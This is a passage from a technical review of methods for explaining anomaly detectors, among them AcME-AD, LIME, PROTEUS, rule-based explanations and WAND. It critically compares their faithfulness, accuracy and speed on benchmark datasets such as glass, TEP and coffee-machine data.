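- One particular alarm had occurred too rarely. It tends to accompany high production, so more of these alarms would have made the hour look normal.
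- The number of changes from idling to reduced performance could also turn off the alert, but the score rose and fell with no clear pattern. Zaccaria and colleagues concluded that this feature was no use for choosing a remedy.

They present the plot as a way to find interventions that could bring a machine back to normal. That claim is too strong for features like the number of alarms, which an operator could reduce by disconnecting the alarm without fixing the machine. The plot shows which changes would affect the detector's score, but someone who knows the machine still has to work out which of them would repair it.

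### Alerts that no single change can turn off

Changing one feature at a time works poorly when two features are each extreme enough to raise the alert alone. Suppose a ventilation unit has extreme airflow and an extreme temperature, and its score is 0.70. Correcting both would lower the score to 0.40, but correcting either one alone lowers it only to 0.62, which is still above the threshold. Each feature therefore gets 0 for Change and Distance to change, and an importance of only 0.224, barely more than feature B got in the earlier example for moving the score by 0.01.

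Shapley values handle this case better because their calculation also includes what happens when both features are unknown. When normal values replace unknown ones, airflow and temperature get 0.15 each, which adds up to the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.70.

The problem is worse if one extreme feature alone can produce the full score of 0.70. Replacing either feature with a normal value then leaves the score unchanged, so Delta is 0 for both responsible features and Ratio is zero divided by zero.

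The glass data suggest that such cases may be common. The forest detected 28 of the 29 samples of headlamp glass, and Zaccaria and colleagues found eight instances where changing one feature could make a sample normal: three for aluminium, two each for barium and potassium, and one for magnesium. At least 20 of the 28 samples therefore had no single feature that could turn off the alert. Headlamp glass should be unusual in both barium and aluminium, which fits this explanation, although some samples may have been mildly unusual on many features instead.

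Zaccaria and colleagues leave interactions between features to future work. Changing two features at a time would reveal many of these interactions, but 12 readings form 66 pairs, and trying every combination of 70 quantiles per feature would require 323,400 scores, more than KernelSHAP needs. Ten quantiles per feature would require 6,600, which seems a reasonable compromise for data with few features.

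### LIME: a linear model around one row

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, changes many features at once. It generates random rows $z$ around the row being explained, scores them with the detector, and fits a linear model by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_j\Bigr)^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for rows closer to the original. The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the explanation. LIME can also replace each $z_j$ with a true-or-false condition. *PARs* (Feng, 2023) illustrates this for a water tank with coefficients of 0.3 for "level above 10" and 0.4 for "valve closed", both pushing towards an alert.

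KernelSHAP's coefficients are Shapley values even if the detector's score is far from linear. LIME's coefficients are meant to describe the detector near one row, so they are informative only if a linear model fits the scores near that row.

LIME usually explains a classifier's probability. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024), which applies LIME to an image detector, notes that anomaly detection has no such probability function. The user has to fit the linear model either to the anomaly score or to the yes-or-no decision. If the user chooses the decision and the row is a clear anomaly, every nearby row may raise an alert too. A model fitted to identical decisions has coefficients of zero, so it can't show which features mattered.

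Fitting the score avoids that, but the result depends on where the random rows lie. Many anomaly scores rise in both directions from a typical value. For example, suppose a detector has one feature and a score of $x^2$, and the row to explain is at $x = 2$. If the random rows follow a bell curve centred on 2, the fitted slope is 4. If they come from normal data centred on 0 and all have equal weight, the slope is 0, because the high scores on either side of 0 cancel out. The feature then seems irrelevant, although it is the only one the detector uses.

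Sampling only very close to the row can also fail. An anomaly far from the other data may have no Isolation Forest splits nearby, and then all the random rows get the same score and the slope is again 0.

### PROTEUS: a few features that reproduce the detector's decisions

LIME fits a new model for every alert. In *AutoML for Explainable Anomaly Detection (XAD)*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2024) fit one model to the detector's decisions on the whole dataset, using at most ten features. The selected features are a global explanation. *CXAD* argues that anomaly detection needs such explanations because most explainers cover only single rows and so don't show what the detector treats as normal overall.

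Their program, PROTEUS, works as follows:

1. The detector labels every training row as an anomaly or not.
2. PROTEUS makes extra anomalies by adding a little random noise to the existing ones. It keeps a noisy copy only if the detector also labels it an anomaly.
3. It combines methods for selecting features with three kinds of classifier and trains each combination to predict the detector's labels. With all their settings, including 0, 3 or 10 noisy copies per anomaly, there are 1,800 combinations.
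4. It tests each combination on rows left out of training and picks the one with the highest ROC-AUC.
5. It trains the winning combination again on all the data.

Here, ROC-AUC measures agreement with the detector, not with the true labels. Myrtakis and colleagues took two precautions against inflated scores. They kept each anomaly and its noisy copies together in every split between training and test sets, so that the classifier wasn't tested on near-duplicates of its training rows. They also corrected for the luck involved in picking the best of many results.

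Unlike AcME-AD, PROTEUS is fast only after an initial training stage. It trains 90,003 models in that stage, which would take about an hour at the two seconds per combination that Myrtakis and colleagues report. The small model can then classify new rows without running the detector.

The PROTEUS experiments used three detectors: Isolation Forest, LODA and the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares the density of rows around a point with the density around its neighbours. The last three columns give each detector's own ROC-AUC against the true labels.

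| Dataset | Rows | Features | Anomalies | LODA | Isolation Forest | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 867 | 5 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 377 | 30 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ionosphere | 358 | 33 | 36% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 257 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

In the synthetic data, some anomalies stand out only in a combination of two features and the others only in a combination of the remaining three. Myrtakis and colleagues added columns of random noise until the table had between 20 and 100 features. They also added noise columns to the real datasets, where these made up as much as 90% of all features. They trained PROTEUS on 70% of the rows and tested it on the rest.

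On the synthetic data, PROTEUS found nearly all of the five relevant features, and at least half of the features it selected were relevant. Its agreement with the three detectors on unseen rows averaged a ROC-AUC of at least 0.96. On the real data, the lowest average was 0.80, for Arrhythmia with 2,570 features.

They also tried selecting the ten features with the highest average KernelSHAP values over the anomalies. This missed more of the relevant features as the noise increased, and the resulting models agreed less well with the detectors.

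These results come from an easier task than PROTEUS would face in practice. The detectors scored the rows before Myrtakis and colleagues added the noise columns, so the noise could not affect any decision. A detector trained on all 100 columns would respond to some of the noise columns, and a faithful explanation would have to include them.

### When the simpler model fits badly

An explanation taken from a simpler model describes the detector only if the model fits it well, so the first step is to check how closely the two agree. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of this agreement when anomalies are rare. In the synthetic data, only 10 of the 867 rows are anomalies, so a model that labels every row normal would agree with a perfect detector on 98.8% of rows and explain none of its alerts. ROC-AUC avoids this problem because it would give that model a score of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

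PROTEUS agreed least with the detectors on Arrhythmia, the dataset on which the detectors also did worst. Myrtakis and colleagues suggest that a row the detector labels wrongly often lies among rows with the opposite label, so only a very complicated boundary could reproduce the mistake. PROTEUS avoids such boundaries because they do badly on unseen rows. The simpler model therefore tends to leave out the detector's mistakes, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to check the detector. PROTEUS also tended to overestimate its agreement with the detectors when agreement was low.

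Myrtakis and colleagues see some of the disagreements between PROTEUS and the detector as useful corrections. Of the rows that the detector flagged and PROTEUS considered normal, about 50% really were normal. Of the rows that only PROTEUS flagged, about 18% were real anomalies. The 50% figure shows skill only if it is higher than the share of false alarms among all the detector's alerts. Even when PROTEUS is right about the data, its model is unfaithful to the detector on those rows, since it can't explain an alert it doesn't reproduce.

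In one example from the Ionosphere dataset, LOF flagged a row that had ordinary values for all nine features PROTEUS had selected. Myrtakis and colleagues conclude that LOF was clearly wrong. But LOF used all 33 features, so it may have flagged the row because of one of the other 24, or because of an unusual combination of ordinary values.

A simpler model that agrees well with the detector over the whole dataset may still explain some alerts badly. Before using its explanation for a particular row, the user should check that it gives that row the same label as the detector, or nearly the same score.

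### Rules in place of weights

*DTOR* (2024), by researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, fits a decision tree to the anomaly scores. The explanation for a row is its path through the tree, which forms a rule such as "airflow above 900 and valve more than 95% open". The row always satisfies its rule, but the rule may still be a poor explanation if the tree's predicted score is far from the detector's.

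Feng also explains alerts with rules, called predicate-based association rules (PARs), but learns them from the training data without using the detector. Each rule describes a pattern in normal rows. In the water tank example, one rule is that if the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open. A row with a level of 11.1, the pump on and the valve closed breaks this rule, so the valve is suspect.

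To find the rules, Feng first divides each numeric feature into ranges, using cut-offs that help predict other features. An algorithm then finds combinations that occur often. A rule's support is the share of all rows that satisfy the whole rule, and its confidence is the share of rows meeting the "if" part that also meet the "then" part. Feng keeps rules with a confidence above 0.9, a support above 0.01 (higher for small datasets), and at most four conditions in the "if" part. Each numeric feature also has a rule that its value should lie within three standard deviations of its mean.

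When a detector flags a row, the program lists the broken rules with the highest values of

$$\frac{\text{support} - 0.01}{0.99} + 5 \times \frac{\text{confidence} - 0.9}{0.1}.$$

Confidence affects the score far more than support does. A rule that always holds but covers 5% of rows scores 5.04, while one that covers 30% and holds 98% of the time scores 4.29. Because the rules are ready in advance, finding the top five for an alert took 0.22 seconds on average. Anchors, a method that searches for conditions under which the detector raises an alert, took 25.7 seconds.

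A broken rule doesn't prove that the feature in its "then" part is at fault. If the tank's rule always holds, then it's also a rule that if the pump is on and the valve is closed, the level should be 10 or less. The same row breaks this second rule, which makes the level sensor suspect. Both rules have a confidence of 1, so their order depends on which rule's "if" part is true more often in normal operation.

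Feng altered one to three features in normal rows from 17 datasets to test how well each method could find them. For the rows that an Isolation Forest or an autoencoder then flagged, Feng checked as many of each method's top features as had been altered, so if two were altered, Feng checked the top two. PARs found 66% of the altered features on average, SHAP 59% and LIME 39%. On three of the four datasets with at least 30 features, LIME found 8% or less, about as many as random guessing would. SHAP used 20 cluster centres as its background, which worked badly for Takeishi and Kawahara, so SHAP might have done better with a different one.

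Because PARs ignore the detector, two detectors that flag the same row get the same explanation, even if they flagged it for different reasons. Feng acknowledges this and argues that users mainly want to know what is wrong with the data. But a false alarm can then come with a convincing rule. Averaged over the datasets, Feng's program found at least one broken rule for 91% of correct alerts and 73% of false alarms. Feng correctly suggests that finding no rule can help users recognise a false alarm, but most false alarms would not be recognised that way. Broken rules were also hard to find in data with few features. On a dataset with three features, the program found one for only 43% of correct alerts.

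### What users preferred

Feng asked 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection systems at work, for example in maintenance or network security, to rank several kinds of explanation by usefulness. They all saw the same table, which explained the water tank anomaly in each format, and Feng told them to assume that every explanation was accurate.

| Method | Form of the explanation | Average rank |
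|---|---|---|
| PARs | A rule for normal behaviour that the row breaks | 1.4 |
| Anchors | Conditions under which the detector raises an alert | 2.3 |
| LIME | A weight for each condition | 3.8 |
| COIN | A weight for each feature | 4.1 |
| SHAP | A positive or negative weight for each feature | 4.1 |
| SOAM | A list of unusual features | 5.3 |

Of the 30 participants, 24 ranked PARs first. Their main reasons were that rules are easier to understand and that a PAR points to a specific suspect feature.

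This is decent evidence that people like rules, but the study used only one, unusually favourable example. The tank rule has two simple conditions and an obvious physical meaning, since an open valve keeps the tank from overfilling. Real rules can be much harder to read. For an anomaly at a water treatment testbed, the top rule had four conditions, including that one pressure reading was between 188.16 and 189.43, and its conclusion was that a tank level should be below 537.59. The participants also didn't diagnose any faults, so the study can't show whether PARs would help them find the right one. And they were told to assume the explanations were accurate, whereas in practice a technician who follows a clear but wrong rule may lose more time than one who gets a vague list.

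## Head-to-head tests of accuracy, faithfulness and speed

Researchers check whether explanations are accurate with four main kinds of test, which measure different things.

| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted anomalies | Change known features in normal rows and see where the explainer ranks them | The explainer finds the features that changed | Real faults may look different |
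| Domain knowledge | Compare the ranking with what experts expect | The explanation agrees with the experts | Experts may not know every relevant feature |
| Deleting features | Replace the top-ranked features with ordinary values and rescore the row | The explanation is faithful to the detector | The result depends on the replacement values |
| Feature selection | Retrain the detector on the top-ranked features alone | Those features are useful for detection | The retrained detector is a different model |

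Only the deletion test measures faithfulness directly. In the other three tests, a faithful explainer can do badly because the detector responds to the wrong features. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore recommend testing explainers on detectors that perform well. This helps, but even a detector that finds most anomalies can respond to features an expert would consider irrelevant.

### An artificial dataset shared by two papers

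Carletti and colleagues built a dataset in which the features that make a point anomalous are known. The first two of its six features are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the other four are random noise. Normal points lie within 3 units of the origin, and anomalies lie 4 to 30 units from it. They trained an Isolation Forest on 1,000 rows, a tenth of them anomalies, and then created 300 more anomalies for testing. Of these, 100 lay along the first axis, 100 along the second, and 100 along the diagonal, where both coordinates matter equally.

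Local-DIFFI and SHAP both ranked the correct feature first for every detected anomaly on the two axes, and both identified the two relevant features for anomalies on the diagonal. Zaccaria and colleagues repeated the test with AcME-AD and KernelSHAP, and both methods found the right features for most of the detected anomalies. The two forests were similar, with an F1 of 0.76 in the first paper and 0.74 in the second.

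These results mainly show that none of the explainers fails badly. The anomalies are extreme on one or two features, so ranking features by their distance from the median would probably have worked too. The test also left out the hardest cases, because both papers explained only the anomalies that the forest detected. Zaccaria and colleagues report an F1 of 0.84 on the 300 test anomalies. Precision must be 1 because the test set has no normal rows, so the forest detected about 219 of the anomalies. The test also contains no correlation anomalies.

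### Barium, aluminium and magnesium

Both papers also used the glass data, which describe 213 samples by their refractive index and the concentrations of eight elements. They treated window glass as normal and glass from containers, tableware and headlamps as anomalous. They then explained the alerts on headlamp glass, for which barium and aluminium should matter most.

| | Carletti and colleagues | Zaccaria and colleagues |
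|---|---|---|
| Rows per tree | 64 | 32 |
| F1 of the forest | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Headlamp samples detected | 28 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Local-DIFFI | Barium and aluminium on top for most samples | Barium and aluminium on top for most samples |
| SHAP | Barium first, magnesium second for almost all samples | Barium or aluminium first for most samples, magnesium usually second to fourth |
| AcME-AD | Not tested | Barium or aluminium first for most samples, magnesium usually second to fourth |

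Carletti and colleagues conclude that Local-DIFFI agrees with prior knowledge better than SHAP does. Zaccaria and colleagues conclude that their three explainers give broadly comparable rankings. The results differ less than these conclusions suggest, because SHAP ranked magnesium high in both papers and only Carletti and colleagues count this as a mistake.

It may not be a mistake, since Visser and colleagues also found magnesium highly important for this glass.

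The difference in F1 doesn't show whether the forests affected the explainers' results. Both forests detected 28 of the 29 headlamp samples, so the less accurate one must have made its extra errors on other glass, either by flagging more windows or by missing more containers and tableware. But the forests had different trees and could have isolated the same headlamp sample in different ways. Running all the explainers on one forest, and repeating this with several random seeds, would separate the effect of the explainer from that of the forest.

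It is also unclear which version of SHAP the first paper used. Carletti and colleagues write only "SHAP", but they describe it as model-agnostic and cite the paper that introduced KernelSHAP, which suggests they used that version. However, their timings fit TreeSHAP better. SHAP took 0.221 seconds per point on the artificial data, which has six features, and 0.109 seconds on the glass data, which has nine. KernelSHAP should have been slower on the glass data, because the number of feature subsets to sample (leaving out the empty and full sets) rises from 62 to 510. Even with the whole dataset as background, the number of rows to score would have risen from 62,000 to about 109,000. TreeSHAP's running time depends on the size of the trees, which were smaller for the glass data.

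The paper alone doesn't show which variant of SHAP was used. If it was TreeSHAP, the comparison was between two model-specific explainers and doesn't show whether a black-box method would have ranked magnesium second.

### WAND against SHAP, LIME and two other detectors

Diop tested explanations on artificial data with 50, 100 or 200 features. Normal rows came from a strongly correlated Gaussian distribution, and each anomaly deviated on three or six randomly chosen features. In one version, those features shifted independently, so the anomaly was visible when looking at one feature at a time. In the other, the shift broke the usual correlations but left each value nearly ordinary.

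The measure was ROC-AUC applied to features instead of rows, or the probability that a responsible feature ranks above an irrelevant one. The last column gives results from a deletion test on 33 real datasets, scored from −1 to 1.

| Explanation | Detector it explained | Single-feature anomalies | Correlation anomalies | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND's directions | WAND | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 |
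| WAND's gradient | WAND | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 |
| ECOD's own terms | ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 |
| Forest's depth-weighted vote | Isolation Forest | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 |

WAND's first explanation is the built-in attribution described earlier. The second multiplies each feature's distance from its median by how fast the score changes with that feature.

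These values are easier to judge when converted to the number of irrelevant features a technician would check before reaching a typical responsible one. With 100 features, three of them responsible, that number is about two for a value of 0.977, about 11 for SHAP's 0.887 and about 40 for LIME's 0.585. For correlation anomalies, it is about 31 even with WAND's better explanation, which is better than chance but not much help in finding a fault.

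ECOD's explanations of correlation anomalies were about as good as SHAP's, but users would rarely see them because ECOD's ROC-AUC for detecting these anomalies was close to chance. WAND's ROC-AUC was 0.91.

Only the first four rows of the table compare explainers of the same detector. In those rows, reading WAND's own calculations worked better than querying WAND from outside. The last two rows each cover a different detector paired with its own explanation, so their results depend on both. Those results are still useful for choosing a complete system, as long as the reader also considers how well it detects anomalies.

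### The forest vote is not DIFFI

The near-chance result for the Isolation Forest comes from a simpler method than DIFFI, which Diop states was not evaluated. The simpler method gives each split on a row's path a vote of $1/(\text{depth}+1)$, so that splits near the root count most. It then averages the votes over the trees and scales them to add up to 1.

Local-DIFFI instead weights splits by the depth of the leaf and divides each feature's total by its number of appearances. Both differences matter here, because Bergþórsdóttir found that weighting splits by their own depth had no effect, and without the division, noise from random feature choices can easily exceed the signal when there are 100 features.

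Local-DIFFI might still have done badly on data with up to 200 features, since each feature would appear on only a few of a row's paths, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### What the deletion test measures

Diop's deletion test has two halves:

1. Start with the flagged row and replace its features with their medians, beginning with the one the explanation ranks highest. Rescore the row as features disappear. A faithful explanation should make the score collapse quickly.
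2. Start with all features at their medians and put the original values back in the same order. A faithful explanation should make the score recover quickly.

Each half gives a curve, measured as a share of the row's original score. Faithfulness is the average height of the second curve minus that of the first. Random rankings averaged −0.004, so the measure separates informative rankings from uninformative ones. WAND's directions were at least as faithful as SHAP on 85% of the datasets.

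However, replacing deleted features with their medians gives WAND an advantage. Both of its explanations multiply by a feature's distance from its median, so a feature at its median always gets a score of zero, and replacing it in the deletion test changes nothing. WAND's explanations and the test therefore treat the same value as ordinary, while SHAP and LIME may use a different one. Diop did not try other replacements, such as means or values from other rows, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

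In the example of the two temperature probes, probe A reads 2, probe B reads 0, and both medians are 0. Replacing A's reading with its median lowers the score from 2 to 0, and replacing B's changes nothing. The test therefore favours an explanation that attributes the anomaly to A alone, although B may be the broken probe, stuck at 0 on a hot day. An explanation that attributes the anomaly equally to both probes describes the conflict better but can't get a better result on this test.

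Replacing one value at a time can also create impossible combinations that raise the score even when the explanation is right. This may have happened in Antwarg and colleagues' test on network attacks. Repeating the test with values from several similar normal rows would show whether a result depends on the medians.

Faithfulness values for different detectors are also hard to compare. WAND's score can fall to about zero when every feature is at its median, but in ECOD each feature still adds $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, because half the rows lie on either side of a median. With nine features, ECOD's score can't fall below about 6.2. If an anomaly's score starts at 20, at least 31% of it remains, so even a perfect explanation can't have a faithfulness above 0.69.

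The standard Isolation Forest score has an even higher floor. A row with a mean path length of 4 scores 0.76, and one with a path length of 12 still scores 0.44, or 58% as much. If Diop used that score, the best possible result for such a row would be about 0.42. The forest vote's 0.031 would be low under any scoring formula, but the gap between ECOD's 0.290 and WAND's 0.629 partly reflects the detectors' different formulas.

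As Diop acknowledges, this test measures agreement with the detector's own score. A high value doesn't mean the explanation has found the real fault.

### Feature selection as a test

Feature selection is an attractive test for real data because it needs no record of which features caused each anomaly, though it does need labels for the anomalies. Researchers rank the features over many alerts, then retrain the detector on the top feature, the top two, and so on, measuring detection each time. If the ranking is good, a few features should be enough to detect the anomalies.

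Carletti and colleagues tested global DIFFI in this way on six public datasets with 18 to 166 features. For each number of features, they trained 30 forests and took the median F1. They compared DIFFI with Laplacian Score and SPEC, two general methods for choosing features without labels. DIFFI was better over a wide range of feature counts on three datasets (cardio, ionosphere and musk) and about as good on the others. Neither of the other methods was designed for anomaly detection, so the result shows that DIFFI's ranking is useful but not that it is better than other explainers' rankings.

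Zaccaria and colleagues compared selecting features by AcME-AD's global ranking with selecting them at random, using 50 forests for each number of features. On the Satellite dataset, which has 36 features, AcME-AD's choices were better except when the forest used only one feature, and the forest did best with six. But random selection is a weak baseline, and they didn't run DIFFI or KernelSHAP on this test.

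Their result on the glass data shows that the best features for detection can differ greatly from those domain knowledge suggests. The forest detected anomalies best with AcME-AD's top four features, which were magnesium, calcium, sodium and refractive index. This ranking would look wrong by the standard of the earlier test, because the top four include neither barium nor aluminium.

Zaccaria and colleagues point out that this ranking covers all the anomalies, not just headlamp glass. That is part of the explanation, since barium and aluminium may be less useful for recognising containers and tableware. But headlamps are 29 of the 51 anomalies, so the four features must be reasonably good at detecting them too. This is further evidence that magnesium deserves a high rank.

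Feature selection and explanation can disagree for several reasons:

- **Redundancy.** If two sensors always record the same fault, a good explanation credits both. A detector that already has one of them gains little from the other, so the test may favour a ranking that puts a weaker but different feature second.
- **Faults in the detector.** If the detector relies on a serial number, a faithful explainer should rank the serial number first. Retraining on that column would detect almost nothing, and the explainer would look bad for having found the problem.
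- **Averaging.** The test uses one ranking for all alerts. It can't show whether the explanation of any particular alert was right.

Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transparent and Efficient Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes through ExIFFI*, use two artificial datasets to show another problem. In the first, one group of anomalies is extreme on feature 0 and an equally large group is extreme on feature 1. In the second, the anomalies sit inside a half-moon of normal points, so both features are needed to recognise them. ExIFFI's global rankings looked much the same for both datasets, with features 0 and 1 on top, so they did not show whether the anomalies could be recognised from one feature or only from both together.

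Removing one of the two features halved the average precision in the first dataset, because the forest could still find the other group of anomalies. In the second dataset, average precision fell almost to zero. The size of the drop therefore depends on how the anomalies are arranged and how many belong to each group, even when the explainer ranks the features correctly in both datasets. ExIFFI's local importances distinguished the two cases. In the first dataset, each anomaly had a high importance on only one feature, while in the second, the two importances rose together.

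### Four explainers on industrial data

Frizzo and colleagues also used feature selection to compare ExIFFI, DIFFI, AcME-AD and KernelSHAP on two labelled industrial datasets. The Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP) dataset has 52 features and comes from a simulated chemical plant. CoffeeData contains the first 15 water-flow readings from each use of a coffee machine, and its anomalies come from reused or missing capsules.

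One study removed features from most to least important, then in the opposite order, retraining the detector along the way. With a good ranking, removing important features first should hurt detection much more than removing unimportant ones first. The study measured the area between the two curves of detection performance, which is negative if the ranking is worse than its reverse.

| Dataset | Best results | Negative results |
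|---|---|---|
| TEP | ExIFFI and AcME-AD | KernelSHAP |
| CoffeeData | ExIFFI | AcME-AD and DIFFI |

ExIFFI was the only explainer that did well on both datasets. AcME-AD was among the best on one but did worse than its own ranking reversed on the other, so results from a single dataset may not generalise.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because DIFFI explained an ordinary Isolation Forest, while the other three methods explained EIF+, a variant of the Extended Isolation Forest. The ordinary forest was the weaker detector on TEP, with an average precision of 0.85 compared with 0.93 for EIF+. Frizzo and colleagues repeated the test of the two model-agnostic methods on the ordinary forest and got similar results.

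KernelSHAP used only 2% of the TEP data as its background, about 700 of 35,600 rows, and its ranking came from the 100 most anomalous rows. Frizzo and colleagues attribute its poor result to the small background, but a background of just the eight nearest rows worked well for Takeishi and Kawahara. Mixing values from unrelated rows may be the bigger problem, since many of the plant's readings depend on each other. Trying a background of similar rows would test this.

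ExIFFI's global ranking also agreed with what engineers know about the plant. One of its top two features was the reading identified as the root cause of one fault, and the other was the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator, which changes as a direct result.

Even ExIFFI's global ranking depends on an estimate of the share of anomalous rows, because it compares predicted outliers with predicted inliers. Users often have to guess this share. In the TEP data, where the true share was about 4%, the ranking was best when the estimate was near that value. It got much worse when the estimate was too low, probably because too few anomalies were left to compare. An estimate that was too high reduced its quality less.

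### Locating the faulty dimensions of a time series

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using time series instead of separate rows. Its benchmark contains 215 recordings of a working cloud storage system, each about 18 hours long, with 171 measurements taken every minute. The researchers caused failures on purpose by disconnecting disks, disrupting servers' network connections and killing storage processes. Labels show when each failure occurred and which measurements belonged to the affected components.

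One study took three of the best detectors from a comparison of 18. The first reconstructs the time series, the second predicts its next values and the third groups similar stretches together. For each detector, the study calculated how much every measurement contributed to the anomaly score and checked whether the labelled measurements ranked near the top. The rankings from all three detectors were almost indistinguishable from random ones.

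Results were worst for disk failures and best for simultaneous failures of storage processes. Much of that difference may reflect how many measurements counted as correct answers. A single disk failure affected 4 of the 171 measurements on average, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Simultaneous process failures affected about 140, so a random guess would be right 82% of the time.

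This is strong evidence that good detection doesn't guarantee a useful built-in explanation, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. The labels mark the components that the researchers attacked, but a failing server also disturbs the rest of the system. A detector may have responded to those wider effects, and its per-feature scores may have reflected that correctly. A fault in one feature can also raise the raw scores of healthy features, as it does in PCA. Stanzione and colleagues didn't test SHAP or any other post hoc explainer, so the benchmark can't show whether one would have done better.

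### Rules need different measures

None of these tests suits explanations in the form of rules. *DTOR* compares its method with Anchors by checking whether a row satisfies its own rule, how many other rows satisfy it, and how often the detector classifies those rows the same way (the rule's precision).

For an Isolation Forest on the glass data, DTOR's rules applied to all 50 test rows and had an average precision of 0.89. Anchors found a valid rule for only 6% of rows, with a precision of 0.16. This comparison is not decisive, because most of the test rows were normal. The forest was set to flag about 5% of its training data, so a rule with no conditions would be about 95% precise for a normal row. The researchers also note that Anchors was much more likely to find rules for anomalies than for normal rows. Reporting the results for anomalies separately would show which method explains them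 better.

### Speed

Model-specific explainers were much faster in every comparison. On the artificial data with six features, Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per point and SHAP took 0.221. On the glass data, Local-DIFFI took 0.019 seconds and SHAP took 0.109. WAND's built-in explanation took 0.04 milliseconds because it reused numbers from scoring. SHAP computed about 9,700 extra scores and took 230 milliseconds, while LIME computed 600 and took 19 milliseconds.

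Frizzo and colleagues timed all four of their explainers on the same computer. PIADE, their third dataset, contains records from packaging machines. The table gives seconds per explained point.

| Dataset | Features | ExIFFI | DIFFI | AcME-AD | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoffeeData | 15 | 0.014 | 0.107 | 0.523 | 4.99 |
| TEP | 52 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 3.60 | 112.42 |
| PIADE | 165 | 0.017 | 0.070 | 16.5 | 138.94 |

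The times for ExIFFI and DIFFI barely depended on the number of features, whereas AcME-AD's rose roughly in proportion or faster. ExIFFI was faster than DIFFI because its software runs the slowest parts in C on several processor cores. The method itself requires more computation than DIFFI, because every slanted split involves all the features.

Zaccaria and colleagues compared the speed of two model-agnostic methods, AcME-AD and KernelSHAP. On the Satellite data, which has 36 features, AcME-AD explained ten anomalies in 15 seconds and KernelSHAP took 686 seconds. The gap was much smaller on the artificial data with six features, where AcME-AD took 0.170 seconds per point and KernelSHAP took 0.394.

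The larger gap depends mostly on KernelSHAP's background, which contained all 6,435 rows of the dataset:

| Background rows | Seconds for ten points |
|---|---|
| 1,609 | 172 |
| 3,218 | 359 |
| 4,826 | 544 |
| 6,435 | 686 |

KernelSHAP's running time is almost exactly proportional to the number of background rows. If this holds for smaller backgrounds, 100 rows would take about 11 seconds, slightly less than AcME-AD takes. Zaccaria and colleagues warn that a smaller background can make the explanation unreliable. That concern is reasonable for random samples, but Takeishi and Kawahara's results suggest that choosing suitable rows matters more than using all of them. Sampling fewer subsets saved less time, and KernelSHAP still took 197 seconds with a quarter of the usual number.

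AcME-AD could probably be much faster too. With 70 quantiles per feature, it needs 2,520 scores per point. KernelSHAP with the full background needs 13.6 million, about 5,400 times as many, but took only 45 times as long. AcME-AD must therefore spend most of its time on something other than scoring, such as preparing the altered rows.

How much speed matters depends on how often alerts arrive. Frizzo and colleagues consider KernelSHAP impractical for industry, and note that the packaging machines can raise four alarms a minute. But each row of the PIADE data summarises a full hour, so even an explanation that takes 139 seconds would be ready long before the next row. Speed matters more for the coffee machine, because its 15 readings cover about seven seconds and the aim is to warn the user while the coffee is still brewing. AcME-AD's half a second is probably acceptable there, but KernelSHAP's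 five seconds may be too slow.

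## The argument for keeping the best-performing detector

Model-specific explainers were faster in every comparison, and some were also more accurate than black-box methods. The main argument for using a black-box method anyway concerns detection. Zaccaria and colleagues made it when they introduced AcME-AD, and Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021), in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, made a similar one for PROTEUS. It has three premises:

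1. No detector is best on every dataset.
2. A model-specific explainer works for only one kind of detector, so a user who relies on it may have to accept a worse detector.
3. A model-agnostic explainer works for any detector, and it is accurate and fast enough to use in practice.

They conclude that users should first choose the best detector for their data and then explain it. This conclusion also depends on users being able to find out which detector is best, a premise neither group states.

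### Whether one detector always wins

*ADBench* (2022) compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets, and none of the unsupervised ones was statistically better than the others. That result alone gives the argument little support, because the argument depends on detectors differing a lot on individual datasets, even if their averages are close. Detectors would also tie if they all performed about equally well on every dataset, and then users could pick the one with the best explainer without losing performance.

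Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, found such differences when they ran 32 unsupervised detectors on 52 datasets. Since real users have no labels for tuning, they averaged each detector's ROC-AUC over a range of sensible settings. They left out three datasets on which almost every detector performed close to chance.

The table shows six of the detectors. One of them, kNN, scores a row by its average distance to its nearest neighbours.

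| Detector | All datasets | 37 "global" datasets | 12 "local" datasets | Musk | Pen-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Isolation Forest | 0.773 | 0.824 | 0.614 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| kNN | 0.766 | 0.774 | 0.740 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.607 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ECOD | 0.709 | 0.780 | 0.492 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| PCA | 0.692 | 0.763 | 0.475 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| LOF | 0.630 | 0.603 | 0.713 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

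The top three averages are within 0.01 of each other, but on Musk the Isolation Forest is perfect and kNN is barely better than chance. Kernel density estimation, which scores rows by how sparse the data are around them, averaged 0.748 overall but 0.08 on Musk. The anomalies in Musk probably lie close together, so each one has near neighbours, which kNN and kernel density estimation treat as a sign of normal data.

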